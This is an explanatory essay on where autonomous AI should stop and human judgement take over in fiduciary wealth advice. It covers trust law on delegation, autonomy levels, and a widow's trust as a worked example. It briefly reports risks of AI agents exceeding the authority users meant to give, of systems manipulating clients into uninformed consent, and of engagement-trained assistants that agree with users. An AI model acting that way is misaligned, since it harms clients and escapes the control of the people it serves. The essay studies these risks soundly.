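# Where autonomous AI should stop and human judgement take over in fiduciary wealth advice: suitability, tax structuring and succession

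## Fiduciary wealth advice and the degrees of automation

Fiduciary wealth advice is advice about money and property from a person or firm legally bound to act loyally and carefully for the client. It covers what to invest in, how to structure assets for tax, and how to pass them on. For decades, software did the calculations and kept the records. Language models can now draft many of the documents an adviser produces, and newer systems can also carry out the steps those documents describe, such as updating a client's record or starting a transfer. *Agentic AI tests client trust for RIAs as Schwab urges guardrails* (Burton, 2026) described American registered investment advisers (RIAs) as moving from AI that drafts to AI that acts. In the same article, Lisa Salvi of the brokerage Schwab said that firms should set permissions and human review before such tools handle client data. Where the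 software should stop depends partly on what the law requires of the adviser and partly on the kind of software.

### Who owes fiduciary duties

In *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025), a case about commissions on car loans, the UK Supreme Court strictly defined a fiduciary as someone who has undertaken to act for another in circumstances that create an obligation of single-minded loyalty, to the exclusion of the fiduciary's own interests. Some relationships, such as that of trustee and beneficiary, always carry this duty. In others, it arises when a person takes on responsibility for another's property or affairs and knows, or ought to know, that the other expects loyalty. The car dealers in the case failed this test because they were openly selling cars for profit, and promising to look for a good finance deal did not change that.

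Trustees legally own property but must manage it for the beneficiaries. Many also have discretion, a power to choose among permitted options, such as which child receives money and when. Loyalty to one beneficiary can then disadvantage another, and the UK Supreme Court accepts that a trustee meets the duty of loyalty by using this power disinterestedly. An executor, who collects a dead person's assets, pays the debts and taxes, and distributes what remains, is in a similar position towards the people who inherit.

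In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 makes investment advisers fiduciaries. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, gives the fullest official account of what this means in its *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019).

A broker, who carries out trades and may recommend them, works under a different rule, Regulation Best Interest. The duty applies when the broker makes a recommendation to a retail customer, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *SEC Approves ‘Best Interest’ Regulation for Broker-Dealers* (2019). The Practising Law Institute's *Broker-Dealer Regulation* (2026) lists its four obligations as disclosure, care, conflict of interest and compliance. The two regimes have grown closer, as the SEC drew on fiduciary principles when it adopted the rule and decided that disclosure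 alone would not meet the standard. The biggest remaining difference is that an adviser who has agreed to supervise an account must keep watching it even if nobody trades, while a broker has no such duty for an ordinary account, where the customer makes the decisions.

It is harder to say whether tax advisers are fiduciaries. Contract and the law of negligence require competent work from them, and professional bodies add rules of conduct, but none of this makes a tax adviser a fiduciary for every purpose. Under the *Hopcraft* test, the answer depends on what the adviser has undertaken to do. An adviser who only calculates a tax bill has promised accuracy, but one who takes charge of a client's affairs, knowing that the client counts on their loyalty, may well owe a duty of loyalty too.

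### Care and loyalty

The SEC divides the adviser's duty into care and loyalty, which together require the adviser to serve the client's best interest at all times. Quoting the legal scholar Arthur Laby, the SEC says the adviser has "to adopt the principal's goals, objectives, or ends".

Care begins with a reasonable understanding of those goals. For a private client, the adviser must at least ask about finances, financial sophistication, investment experience and aims. A comprehensive plan generally requires more information, including marital status, tax status and insurance. The adviser may usually rely on the client's answers and does not breach the duty if they prove misleading. But answers go out of date, and the adviser may have to ask again after learning that the client has retired or their marriage has ended, or when tax law changes.

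The adviser must then reasonably believe that the advice serves the client's objectives, after investigating the investment well enough not to rely on materially wrong or incomplete information. Choosing the cheapest product without further analysis is not enough. The duty of care also includes best execution, or seeking the most favourable total cost or proceeds when the adviser selects the brokers for a trade, and monitoring, the extent of which depends on what the client has agreed to. A client who pays a yearly percentage for continuing management can expect a good deal of monitoring, while one who pays a single fee for a one-off plan can probably expect none.

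The duty of loyalty forbids an adviser to put its own interests ahead of the client's. The adviser must remove a conflict of interest or disclose it specifically enough for the client to give informed consent. The SEC does not accept a warning that the adviser "may" have a conflict when the conflict already exists. Even if the client consents, the advice must still be in the client's best interest. The adviser and client can agree to narrow the adviser's role, but they cannot waive the fiduciary duty as a whole.

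According to a footnote in the same document, automated advisers owe their clients the same fiduciary duty as every other adviser registered with the SEC. American regulation therefore already accepts advice given without a human adviser, and holds the firm providing it to the ordinary standard.

### Six stages and three kinds of decision

An adviser's work for a client has six stages. In fact-finding, the adviser gathers the client's circumstances and wishes. In analysis, the adviser turns these into options with costs, risks and tax consequences, and in the recommendation, picks one and gives reasons. The decision belongs to the client in an ordinary advisory account, to the adviser where the client has granted discretion, and to the trustee in a trust. Execution puts the decision into effect through trades, signatures and filings. Monitoring means checking whether the arrangement still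 suits the client.

The SEC quotes an older scheme by Tamar Frankel and Laby that divides an adviser's work into identifying the client's needs, planning a strategy to meet them and choosing securities. The scheme stops at the advice, which made sense when a person always carried out the rest. It is less useful once the same system can both recommend a transfer and make it, because the client's chance to refuse comes between those two steps.

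AI has reached these stages unevenly. Morningstar's *Retirement Plan Advisors and AI* draws on a survey of 338 advisers to workplace retirement plans. About 72% of them use AI at least experimentally for meeting notes, yet 64% avoid it for the weightier work of fiduciary documentation and drafting investment policy statements. The figures are only a rough guide to private wealth advice, because these advisers serve employers' plans.

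Suitability is the requirement that a recommendation fit the client's objectives, finances, knowledge and capacity to bear loss. For advisers, it forms part of the duty of care. It depends on the client and how the product is used, as well as on the product itself. In an SEC example, derivatives may suit a cautious client as a hedge against interest-rate risk but not as a bet on the market's direction. The same client might sensibly own a share outright but not with borrowed money.

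Tax structuring means arranging ownership, timing or legal form to change the tax due. A client might sell a holding in April instead of March, give shares to a spouse before a sale, or hold property through a company. Much of this work is applying published rules and doing arithmetic, which software does well. The rest depends on facts such as where a client really lives or why a transaction took place, and a tax authority may dispute those facts years later.

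Succession is the passing of wealth and control to the next generation, during the owner's lifetime or at death, through wills, gifts, trusts and shares in family companies. It affects people who are not the adviser's clients and may be in conflict with one another. The person whose wishes count most has often died by the time the difficult questions come up.

### Kinds of system

The robo-adviser is the oldest of the systems now in use. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) describes the usual workflow. A questionnaire records the client's goals, time horizon and tolerance for risk. The program builds a portfolio from the answers, typically with Modern Portfolio Theory, a method for balancing expected return against risk. It then rebalances the holdings as markets move, and may sell some at a loss to reduce the tax on gains elsewhere. A rule-based robo-adviser produces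 the same portfolio whenever it is given the same answers. Newer platforms add machine learning, but robo-advisers still seldom cover estate planning or tax over a client's whole life.

A language-model assistant can handle a much wider range of tasks and is less predictable. It generates text in response to a request, so an adviser can have it summarise a trust deed or draft a letter about a pension. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) on AI in retail finance, notes that such models can give different answers to similar questions, and plausible answers that are wrong. But the person who reads the answer still decides what to do next.

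An AI agent plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a trading system, without a person directing each step. *Agentic AI moves advisory firms beyond the chatbot, executives say* (Greenberg, 2026) contrasts this with a chatbot, which waits for a prompt. Mills complains that some products sold as agents are old rule-based workflows. He says a genuine agent decides how to approach a task, which tools to use and when to seek human input. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert lists agents that American brokerage firms have begun to explore, including systems that devise and execute trading strategies. Ruppert, an executive at FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, warns that agents may exceed the authority their users meant to give and that, unlike employees, they "lack tacit knowledge".

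### The autonomy spectrum

Mills describes how far a person has stepped back using five human roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. He takes them from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Such scales are much older than language models. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea equipment, and compares them with the levels of driving automation.

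The level name "consultant" refers to the human here, whereas a rival scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses it for the AI. Mills is also inconsistent about this level: in his summary, the AI recommends and the human decides, but in his diagram, the AI leads and the human gives guidance. The example below follows the diagram, which is closer to Feng, McDonald and Zhang.

Suppose a widow of 70 has a £2 million portfolio. She wants her two children to benefit from it eventually, she worries about her son's debts, and her adviser has suggested a trust. If she goes ahead, the trustees will legally own the portfolio, the transfer may trigger tax, and she may be unable to take the money back.

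When the adviser is the operator, the software helps on request. The adviser decides what to do and in what order, and asks the software to summarise a draft deed or list the holdings with large untaxed gains. The software may suggest a next step, but it does nothing until the adviser agrees.

As a collaborator, the adviser shares the planning with the system, which drafts a list of tasks for the adviser to edit. The adviser keeps the conversation with the widow about her son and leaves the system to prepare the schedule of assets and compare trust types. The two work in parallel, and the adviser can take back any task partway through.

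At the consultant level, the system leads. It produces a whole plan, including a type of trust and a timetable for moving the assets, and asks the adviser for preferences, such as whether the children should receive income now and who might serve as trustee. The adviser can pause the work or send it back for changes, but may be unable to take it over. The plan therefore depends heavily on what the system asks. If no prompt touches on debts, the plan will reflect the son's troubles only if the adviser thinks to raise them.

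An approver sees the case at a few chosen points. The agent selects the trust, completes the deed, prepares the transfer instructions and tax forms, and stops for a signature. Feng, McDonald and Zhang use the example of a written report, where a consultant-level agent may ask what the user needs from the report, while an approver-level agent has already picked a format and seeks only confirmation. In the widow's case, the agent would already have chosen the trust. They think this level suits large numbers of lower-stakes decisions, but the stakes of her decision are higher. They leave open how to keep disengaged users from approving without looking, and how to ensure that an agent recognises which of its actions are consequential.

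At the observer level, the user only watches the agent work. The widow might agree in advance that her estate should stay below a certain value, and the agent would then move assets into the trust whenever the estate rose above it, logging each transfer. Feng, McDonald and Zhang give the user only an emergency off-switch at this level. Mills's version is milder because the agent stays within limits that people have set beforehand. Neither safeguard helps the widow much once the trustees own the portfolio, because switching off the agent does not bring it back. Feng, McDonald and Zhang accept that the risks of full autonomy may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they also make the fair point that some material is so complex that a person who intervenes will add errors the agent would have avoided.

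The spectrum allows for only one human, but this case has at least three: the client, the adviser and the trustee. If the widow approved each transfer on her phone while the adviser only monitored, the same arrangement would be at two levels at once. Feng, McDonald and Zhang also define "user" to include other AI systems, so an approval in their scheme need not come from a person. A rule that requires human approval therefore has to specify who must give it.

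A firm can choose a different level of automation for each part of the job. It could let an agent monitor the portfolio continuously, share the analysis with it, and leave the deed entirely to people. An agent's capability does not determine the level either, since developers can make a powerful agent consult its user before every action or let a simple program run unattended. A robo-adviser that rebalances overnight is already close to the observer end of the scale, but only for one narrow task that a later trade can largely reverse.

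Mills expects retail firms to automate routine, easily reversed work the most and to keep stronger controls on high-value steps. Some institutions are much more restrictive. The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access* reports that Citigroup and Bank of America have restricted AI agents' access to client accounts, though it also mentions a commercial motive, since banks profit from idle cash that an agent might move elsewhere.

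The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports the FCA's view that a regulated firm and its senior managers stay responsible for compliance whether they build the AI system or buy it. Someone therefore always answers for the widow's trust, even at the observer level. The open question is at which stages, and for which decisions, the law or good practice should also require a person to decide or approve.

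## Whether a fiduciary may let software decide

One argument for keeping a person in charge is that a fiduciary owes the client an exercise of judgement, and a good result does not make up for its absence. Software cannot owe that duty or perform it for someone who does, so on this argument the fiduciary must decide, however good the software is. Trust law is the best place to test the argument, because courts have long had to work out what exercising a discretion involves and how much of it a trustee may delegate.

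### The duty to consider

*Modern trustee decision-making* (Studer, 2016) describes a trustee's duty to consider a discretionary power from time to time and to reach an independent conclusion in good faith. It cites an Australian executor who let a company delay repaying a debt to the estate until the company went into liquidation and the whole sum was lost. A statute protected executors who gave debtors time in good faith, but the court refused him that protection because he had not decided to give the company time and had merely left matters alone.

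The leading English case is *Turner v Turner*, decided in 1983. A farmer had set up a discretionary trust he did not understand, with family friends as trustees. For years they signed whatever the solicitors put in front of them, including three deeds meant to exercise their power over the trust property. They did not know they had any choice, and according to Studer they thought reading the documents would intrude on the farmer's private affairs. Mervyn Davies J held that trustees who had never applied their minds to a power had not exercised it, so the deeds were void. His reasoning did not depend on whether the deeds were sensible.

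Lange (2026) makes the same point on philosophical grounds in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*. A trustee who puts trust money into a venture from which she personally profits has breached her duty even if the venture succeeds. A fiduciary who could have learned something relevant and did not has also breached her duty, even if her decision turns out to be correct.

The best reason to value a trustee's judgement apart from its result is that many trust decisions have no agreed measure of success. Robert Walker J, in a passage that Studer quotes, observed that trustees often have to weigh factors that are "incommensurable", meaning they share no common scale. One example is weighing a daughter's need for a house deposit against a son's need for protection from his creditors. If no later event will show which payment was right, the most a beneficiary can ask for is honest and informed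 thought from the person the settlor (the creator of the trust) chose. Courts also respect the settlor's choice and will not replace a trustee's proper decision with their own. This reason is much weaker for a choice between two index funds, because anyone can compare their costs and returns.

The law's standard is also fairly modest. Studer writes that trustees need not be right every time or collect information indefinitely. In *Re Manisty's Settlement*, Templeman J even held that a court cannot judge the adequacy of the trustees' consideration. A court will still strike down a decision that no reasonable trustees could have reached, such as choosing a beneficiary by height.

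### What a trustee may pass to others

Suppose the widow with the £2 million portfolio has gone ahead, and her trustees now have discretion over what each child receives. A trustee is using a tool when she has software calculate how long the fund would last at different withdrawal rates. She is taking advice when a solicitor or an AI system recommends paying the daughter's deposit and holding back the son's share, and she weighs the recommendation before acting. She is delegating a function when she appoints an investment manager to choose the portfolio's shares. She has abdicated the decision if she lets an AI agent pay the children whatever sums it computes, or if she signs the payment forms without reading them.

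In *Scott v The National Trust* (1998), Robert Walker J said that it was for "advisers to advise and for trustees to decide". He also said, in a fuller passage reproduced by Bleasdale (2021) in *Trustees Decisions*, that trustees must inform themselves before deciding, which quite often means consulting experts. But they may not delegate their discretions, even to experts, without authority to do so. Canadian law is similar. *Executor/Trustee Must Decide and Not Delegate* cites *McLellan Properties v Roberge* (1947) for the general rule that trustees must perform their duties personally unless the terms of their appointment allow otherwise.

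American trustees once could not properly let someone else select investments, according to a 1959 statement of trust law quoted in the commentary to Colorado's statute, *Colo. Rev. Stat. § 15-1.1-109*. Most states have since adopted the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law that reversed this rule. Section 9, as it appears in the Rhode Island Legislature's *Rhode Island Uniform Prudent Investor Act* (1996), lets a trustee delegate any investment or management function that a prudent trustee of comparable skill could properly delegate. The trustee must take care in choosing the agent, setting the terms and reviewing the agent's work. A trustee who does this is not liable for the agent's decisions. The agent owes the trust a duty of reasonable care and submits to the jurisdiction of the state's courts.

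English statute treats investing trust money differently from distributing it. Under the *Trustee Act 2000*, trustees of a private trust may authorise "any person" to act as their agent, but they may not delegate decisions about whether or how to distribute the assets, the power to appoint new trustees, or the choice of whether to charge fees to income or capital. They may delegate investment only by a written agreement that binds the agent to a written policy statement, and must keep both the policy and the agent under review. A separate power allows an individual trustee to delegate even her discretions by power of attorney, though again to a person.

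These rules fit software badly because they were written for agents who can accept duties and be sued. A trustee who licenses a portfolio program has probably not delegated in the statutory sense. She is using a tool, so she cannot claim the protection that careful delegation brings, which covers only the acts of an agent. If she appoints an investment firm that runs the same program, the firm is her agent and the protection is available, even if the trades are identical. Her lawyer should still read the firm's terms, since the English Act allows a clause limiting the agent's liability only where it is reasonably necessary.

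### Whether software can owe or perform the duty

It is fairly clear that software cannot owe a fiduciary duty today. It has no legal personality and no assets from which to compensate anyone, so a beneficiary could not enforce a duty placed on it.

Lange places the fiduciary duty on the company behind the assistant, so his argument does not depend on whether an AI could itself be a fiduciary. Developers control how an assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it changes. Users cannot inspect those choices, and they come to rely on the assistant over months of use. In Lange's view, these conditions create a fiduciary relationship only if the developer also undertakes to act in the user's interest. He argues that a developer does so by designing an assistant that presents itself as acting for the user, and that this undertaking binds the developer even if the contract disclaims it. On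 his account, the developer then owes the user loyalty, care, good faith and candour. If a different company controls the relevant features, that company owes the corresponding duties.

For wealth advice, loyalty would matter most. If a developer trains an assistant partly to keep users engaged, the developer's own interest shapes the advice. Lange would require the developer to remove this conflict, or to neutralise it if it cannot be removed, and to stop the activity if neither is possible. He thinks such a conflict is harder to deal with than a human adviser's commission, which is separate from the advice.

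English courts may be reluctant to go that far. Even if its product has a caring manner, a company that openly sells subscriptions could rely on *Hopcraft*, where the car dealers' open pursuit of profit counted against finding a fiduciary duty. Lange's account is more persuasive as ethics than as a prediction of what those courts would hold. Even if they accepted it, the trustee would still owe her own duty alongside the developer's.

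A harder question is whether software can perform a duty that someone else owes. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) use "Fiduciary AI" for a system that upholds the duties of the person or company operating it. They propose six steps for designing or auditing one. The designer establishes the context and its rules, identifies the principals (the people the system must serve), assesses their best interests, and combines those interests if there are several principals. The system must then be loyal to those interests and meet the standard of care for that context. Benthall and Shekman accept that following the steps cannot guarantee compliance while the law is unsettled.

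Their method works best for investment. The prudent investor rule already defines the beneficiaries' interest in terms of modern portfolio theory, so the designer has a legal target. Without such a rule, the system has to learn what the client wants, and part of the judgement moves to the designer. Benthall and Shekman use a standard formula from reinforcement learning, a method of training software by reward:

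Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[V(s′)]

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus β times the expected value of the situation that follows, where β is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A low β describes an impatient client. If β is 0.95 a year, £100,000 in ten years is worth about £60,000 to the client now, but at 0.90 it is worth only about £35,000. Benthall and Shekman suggest that a system might learn a client's goals at one level of patience and then advise as though the client were more patient. A good human adviser does something similar when urging a client to save. But whoever sets β decides how far to override the client's own preferences, possibly years before the client asks for advice.

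The problem is worse when there are several beneficiaries. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Benthall and Shekman discuss, shows that every method of choosing one winner from voters' rankings gives one voter control, limits the outcome to two possibilities or lets some voters gain by misstating their preferences. A program that divided a trust fund according to the children's stated wishes would face a similar difficulty, since a child could gain by exaggerating his or her needs. One sensible remedy is to let the system leave some options unranked, but a person must then make the hardest choices.

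The better objection to the argument concerns corporate trustees. A trust company has no mind and performs its duties through officers and staff. If the law can treat an employee's thinking as the company's, it could perhaps do the same with the output of a system that the company chose, tested and supervises. This is logically possible, but Studer's account of the present law places a corporate trustee's independent judgement in its "responsible officers and staff", and a program is not an officer or a member of staff.

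### A trustee who always agrees with the AI

If a trustee has read every recommendation an AI system made over five years and adopted them all, that record alone does not show a breach. Trustees may follow a good solicitor's advice for decades, and the law does not require them to disagree occasionally to prove their independence. Unlike the trustees in *Turner*, she knows the choice is hers and has read what she signs.

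But a trustee can read the documents without considering the decision. Studer discusses Lord Walker's warning in *Pitt v Holt* that a settlor's wishes are always relevant, but that trustees' decisions are open to serious question if those wishes displace all independent judgement. The same reasoning should apply to a machine's recommendation. A trustee who would have signed whatever appeared on the screen has abdicated the decision, even if she read the documents first.

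In another of Studer's cases, the settlor of an Isle of Man trust wanted to put 40% of the fund into discretionary trusts for his sons. A representative of the trustee misunderstood him and reported 60%, and the trustee made the appointment on that basis. Lightman J found that the trustee had failed in its duty to ascertain the settlor's true wishes. An AI summary could contain the same mistake, and a trustee who read only the summary, however carefully, would have no way to notice it. She needs to check the facts on which the recommendation depends, at least where an error would change the answer.

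A trustee does not have to reconstruct the mathematics. In *Scott*, the judge acknowledged the difficulty that lay trustees face with highly technical advice, and Studer summarises the rule as requiring them to assess it as best they can. A trustee who can explain why the payment suits this family, and what would have changed her mind, has probably done enough. The argument therefore requires less than its supporters may hope, because although a person must really decide, a court will seldom examine how well she did so. Whether the trustee's review catches errors in practice is a separate, empirical question.

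### A trust deed that lets an AI decide

A settlor can override the rule against delegation. Robert Walker J made an exception for trustees with authority to delegate, and the English Act leaves in place any wider powers that the deed gives trustees. Greenleaf Trust's *Trustee’s Duty to Delegate* (2023) describes the American act as a default rule that the terms of a trust can expand, restrict or eliminate. So if the widow writes into the deed that an AI is to decide what her children receive, the trustees cannot simply answer that the law forbids delegation.

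Much depends on how the trust is drafted. If the settlor names an AI system as trustee, the appointment should fail, since software cannot own property or owe duties. If the settlor says that the trustees may use the system to make distributions, they still have to decide each time whether to use it. They should consider whether it is working properly and whether the family's circumstances have changed.

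The most difficult case is a deed that requires the trustees to pay whatever sum the system produces. On one view, this gives them no discretion. The payment depends on an external result, as a rent can depend on an inflation index, and trustees cannot abdicate a judgement that the settlor never entrusted to them. This seems right for a fixed program with known inputs. It is less convincing for a language model, because its answers vary and the developer may replace it with another version.

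It is uncertain how a court would treat such a clause, but the court would have to face a problem that Lange's work raises. He argues that people who accept one configuration of a system have not authorised the developer to impose a different one. The widow may have tested and trusted the system available when she signed, but her children could be receiving payments under its successor 20 years later. A careful deed would specify who may approve a new version and what happens if the service closes, and both provisions would bring a person back into the arrangement.

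This case seriously limits the overall argument. If a settlor can validly remove the trustee's discretion, the need for a human decision depends on what she entrusted to the trustee, and fiduciary law does not impose it in every case. Anyone who thinks no machine should ever settle a family's inheritance needs a further reason, such as that the machine lacks relevant facts or that its mistakes are hard to reverse.

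### Clients who consent to automation

An ordinary adviser's position differs from a trustee's because a client can decide what service to buy, whereas the beneficiaries of a trust usually did not choose its terms. If a client agrees that a program may rebalance her portfolio within set limits, nobody has promised her a human decision about each trade. The SEC already accepts automated advisers, so the case for human judgement cannot depend on a person making every investment decision.

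In *Navigating the AI Frontier in Wealth Management and Fiduciary Liability*, practitioners Dameron and McLaughlin (2024) advise family offices, the private firms that manage rich families' affairs, to use AI to complement fiduciary decision-making, not replace it. They warn of liability if a flawed tool causes losses or fails to account for a client's risk tolerance. This advice is prudent, but it does not show that a fiduciary must refuse a client who wants automation.

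Human advice also has a poor record in some respects. Feng and colleagues cite research on Canadian households in which advisers' characteristics explained more of the variation in clients' portfolios than the clients' age, risk tolerance or investment horizon did. Advised portfolios cost about 2.5% a year, some 1.5 percentage points more than comparable lifecycle funds, which adjust their mix of investments as the investor ages. A client who insists on a human decision may therefore pay more for a portfolio that mainly reflects the adviser's tastes. Advisers must still exercise judgement, but this evidence weakens the assumption that a client with a human adviser receives it.

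Benthall and Shekman argue that a principal's consent is not enough to fulfil a fiduciary duty. Few people read digital contracts, and a system trained to maximise some target can learn to present choices in ways that obtain uninformed agreement. The operator must design the interface so that, as far as possible, clients consent only when doing so serves their interests. Obeying an instruction is not always enough either. They give the example of an email provider that keeps deleted messages for a short time in case the user deleted them by accident. A wealth platform could similarly hold a large, unusual withdrawal for a day.

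Lange adds that consent at sign-up does not cover everything that happens later. Users forget an early warning that an assistant tends to agree with them, or assume it does not apply to their current conversation. Lange would require a developer making a material change to give users advance notice, reasons and time to leave. By the same reasoning, a wealth firm that replaced the model behind its service would need to tell the widow before relying on her earlier agreement.

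The argument therefore applies only partly to the ordinary adviser. The widow can agree to let software make particular decisions, but the firm must still judge whether that arrangement suits her and keep checking it for as long as it has promised to monitor the account. If she is paying for a named adviser's personal judgement, the firm cannot substitute a program without telling her. If that adviser also becomes a trustee for her children, the consent she gave as a client does not cover automating the trustee's decisions. Studer notes that even all the beneficiaries together cannot direct trustees how to exercise their powers.

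## Family facts that a client file does not hold

The widow's adviser knows things about her children that are not in the firm's file. This gap leads to a second argument for keeping a person in charge. Good advice depends on facts about the family, and some of those facts cannot be encoded, meaning put into a form a system can use. Since a system works only with what someone has encoded, on this argument a person who knows the family must make the decision.

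The first premise is hard to dispute for a trust or a large gift, but it matters much less for a rebalancing trade, where market prices and an agreed allocation determine nearly everything. The weak point is the word "cannot". A fact may be missing because nobody wrote it down, nobody asked, nobody can put it into words, someone is hiding it, or the client has not decided. Each gap has a different remedy, and software can supply some of them.

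### Five kinds of missing context

Advisers often know things that they never record. Years ago the widow mentioned that her son had never repaid £40,000 he borrowed from his sister. Her adviser remembers this and would hesitate to put the daughter in charge of her brother's share, but the file lists only the children's names and dates of birth. Access to meeting notes would fill much of this gap. Los Angeles Business Journal's *AI Rewires Wealth Advice* describes Hazel, a tool from the company Altruist that records, transcribes and summarises client meetings. A full transcript would include the loan, but a summary might leave it out as small talk. The tool also has no record of meetings held before the firm started using it, so the adviser would have to dictate what she remembers of those.

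Other facts are missing because nobody asked for them. Suppose the daughter has a disabled son who receives means-tested benefits. Money left to him outright could end those benefits, and a suitable trust might avoid that, but the firm's form has no question about grandchildren. The robo-adviser questionnaire that Feng and colleagues describe would miss him too. A better questionnaire would catch any fact its designer had thought of. A long conversation with an AI could go further, since one answer can prompt a question that is not on any form. But every question takes the client effort to answer. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) models this trade-off. The user has *n* preferences, and the system asks about *k* of them and guesses the rest. The user gains from an accurate result and loses a little with each question. On that model, a system built for impatient users should ask little and guess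 a lot. That is tolerable when the task is booking a restaurant, but dangerous when it is setting up a trust.

Tacit knowledge is harder to supply. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed it up in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick a familiar face out of a crowd without being able to explain how. An adviser who has been meeting the widow for 15 years may know in the same way that "whatever you think best" means she dislikes the proposal. The South African adviser Matthew Marrian claims in Business Day that the best advisers notice the pause when a client professes to be comfortable with risk, and the tension between spouses when emigration comes up.

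Unlike a questionnaire, a recording captures pauses. Polanyi's example also now counts partly against the argument, because software has learned from examples to recognise faces, although nobody could write down the rules. A machine may therefore learn what people cannot explain if it has enough examples, but for one widow there are very few. She may have had 30 meetings, most of them unrecorded, and the record does not show which of her silences meant consent. For this reason, Ruppert's remark that AI agents lack tacit knowledge is fair, though an adviser who took over the account last month lacks it too.

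Clients also withhold things. The widow tells people that her son's debts come from a failed restaurant, when they come from gambling. An AI may be better than a person at getting clients to disclose such facts. Zaino, in *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*, reports research by Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang in which participants rated human advisers as more competent than AI. They were willing to tell a financial adviser about a medical emergency but less willing to admit to frivolous spending. Eric So told MIT Sloan that embarrassed people turn to AI for professional advice because it does not judge them. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of a health-coaching system, participants told the system about painful events, including a relative's death, more freely than they would normally tell other people.

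If the widow's late husband had another child whom the family has never met, her main worry will be who might find out, rather than embarrassment. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who chose to confide in a human rated humans as more confidential than AI, while those who chose AI rated it as more confidential than humans. Wealthy clients also have a legal reason for caution. Eduardo Arista, a lawyer at Holland & Knight, warns in *What Wealth Advisors Should Tell Clients Who Use AI For Guidance?* (Burroughes, 2026) that legally privileged information may lose its protection once a client enters it into a consumer tool that trains on users' inputs. The widow might therefore tell a chatbot about the gambling but not about the child. Meeting notes would contain neither fact, because she has told nobody.

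Sometimes a fact is missing because the client has not made up her mind. The widow does not know whether being fair to her children means giving them equal shares or protecting the one who might lose his. If a form requires an answer, she will tick a box, and a system will treat the tick as a settled wish. People change their answers even to much simpler questions. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,712 American households in which the same person answered a four-option question about financial risk in 2007 and again in 2009. Some 41% chose a different option the second time. The financial crisis between the two interviews explains part of the change, but in a separate six-month retest with no crisis, about a third of people still moved by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 10.

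The widow has not decided yet, so neither a conversation nor old notes can uncover her decision. Talking with a person or an AI can help her make up her mind, and old notes can at least show that she has changed it before. Either one that helps her decide will also influence the decision, if only by choosing which child's situation to discuss first.

### A charitable trust for clients who gave little

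Joshua Landsman, a wealth strategist at Wilmington Trust, told Burroughes about clients preparing to sell a business. They had researched trusts with AI, which had offered a charitable remainder trust as an option. Landsman asked how much they gave to charity each year. They said less than $25,000, and he explained why the trust was probably wrong for them.

A charitable remainder trust pays an income to the donors, or to people they name, for life or for a fixed term of up to 20 years, and whatever remains then goes to charity. The donors cannot take the assets back. Business owners usually transfer their shares to the trust before they commit to a sale, and the trust then sells them. The trust is generally exempt from income tax, so it pays no capital gains tax on the sale, and the owners pay the tax gradually as they receive their yearly payments. They also get an income tax deduction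 for the charity's expected share. Under US federal law, the yearly payment must be at least 5% of the trust's value, and the charity's expected share must be worth at least 10% of what the owners put in.

Suppose the shares are worth $10 million and cost the owners almost nothing. If they sell directly and pay the 20% federal rate, they keep about $8 million, ignoring other taxes. The trust could invest the whole $10 million and, at 5%, pay them $500,000 in the first year. This is attractive for a couple who already intend to leave a large sum to a hospital, but a poor choice for a couple who want their children to have the money, because the children receive nothing from the trust when their parents die.

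After reviewing the clients' cash-flow needs and legal documents, Landsman suggested that they consider selling shares to an "intentionally defective grantor trust" before the main sale. They would remain liable for income tax on the trust's assets, so they would lose the tax deferral that the charitable trust offers. But later growth in the shares can pass to the family outside the clients' taxable estate, whereas the charitable trust gives away what is left.

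The family information was missing in this case because nobody had asked for it, so the case does not show that family context cannot be encoded. Annual giving is a single number that a web form or chatbot could have requested. Landsman blames clients for leaving out relevant information, which they do because they cannot identify all the issues themselves. But these clients had not volunteered the figure to him either. He got it because he knew that the trust makes sense only for people who want to give, and a developer could build that check into software now.

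The figure was not conclusive, because some people give little during their lives and plan a large gift at death. A careful adviser would have to ask about that too. Landsman does not say which tool the clients used or what they typed, and the AI may well have explained that the remainder goes to charity. An adviser writing on Mondaq describes a similar case, in which a client spent considerable time entering details of her investments and pensions but still received several unsuitable suggestions. The adviser thought the AI could not identify the right questions to ask. Both advisers have a commercial interest in showing that AI advice falls short, so controlled experiments are better evidence.

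### Experiments on asking clients what they want

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, analysed results from 60 of the 64 people they recruited through a university. Each participant read a story of 150 to 200 words about an investor, then played that investor in a conversation with an AI adviser. One investor wanted growth and liked healthcare, another wanted steady dividends, and the third took risks on undervalued companies. The AI had to discover three preferences from each story by asking questions, which typically took about five minutes. A human financial expert did the same job with three participants per story.

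On average, the expert correctly identified 85% of the preferences and the AI advisers 70%, where guessing would score 50%. Both scored 78% on the growth investor. On the dividend seeker, the AI advisers scored 82% and the expert 89%. On the risk-taker, the AI advisers scored only 53%, against the expert's 89%. Some participants had confused growth shares with value shares, or cyclical companies with non-cyclical ones. The model also sometimes replaced a stated preference with a different one, especially when participants were unsure or contradicted themselves.

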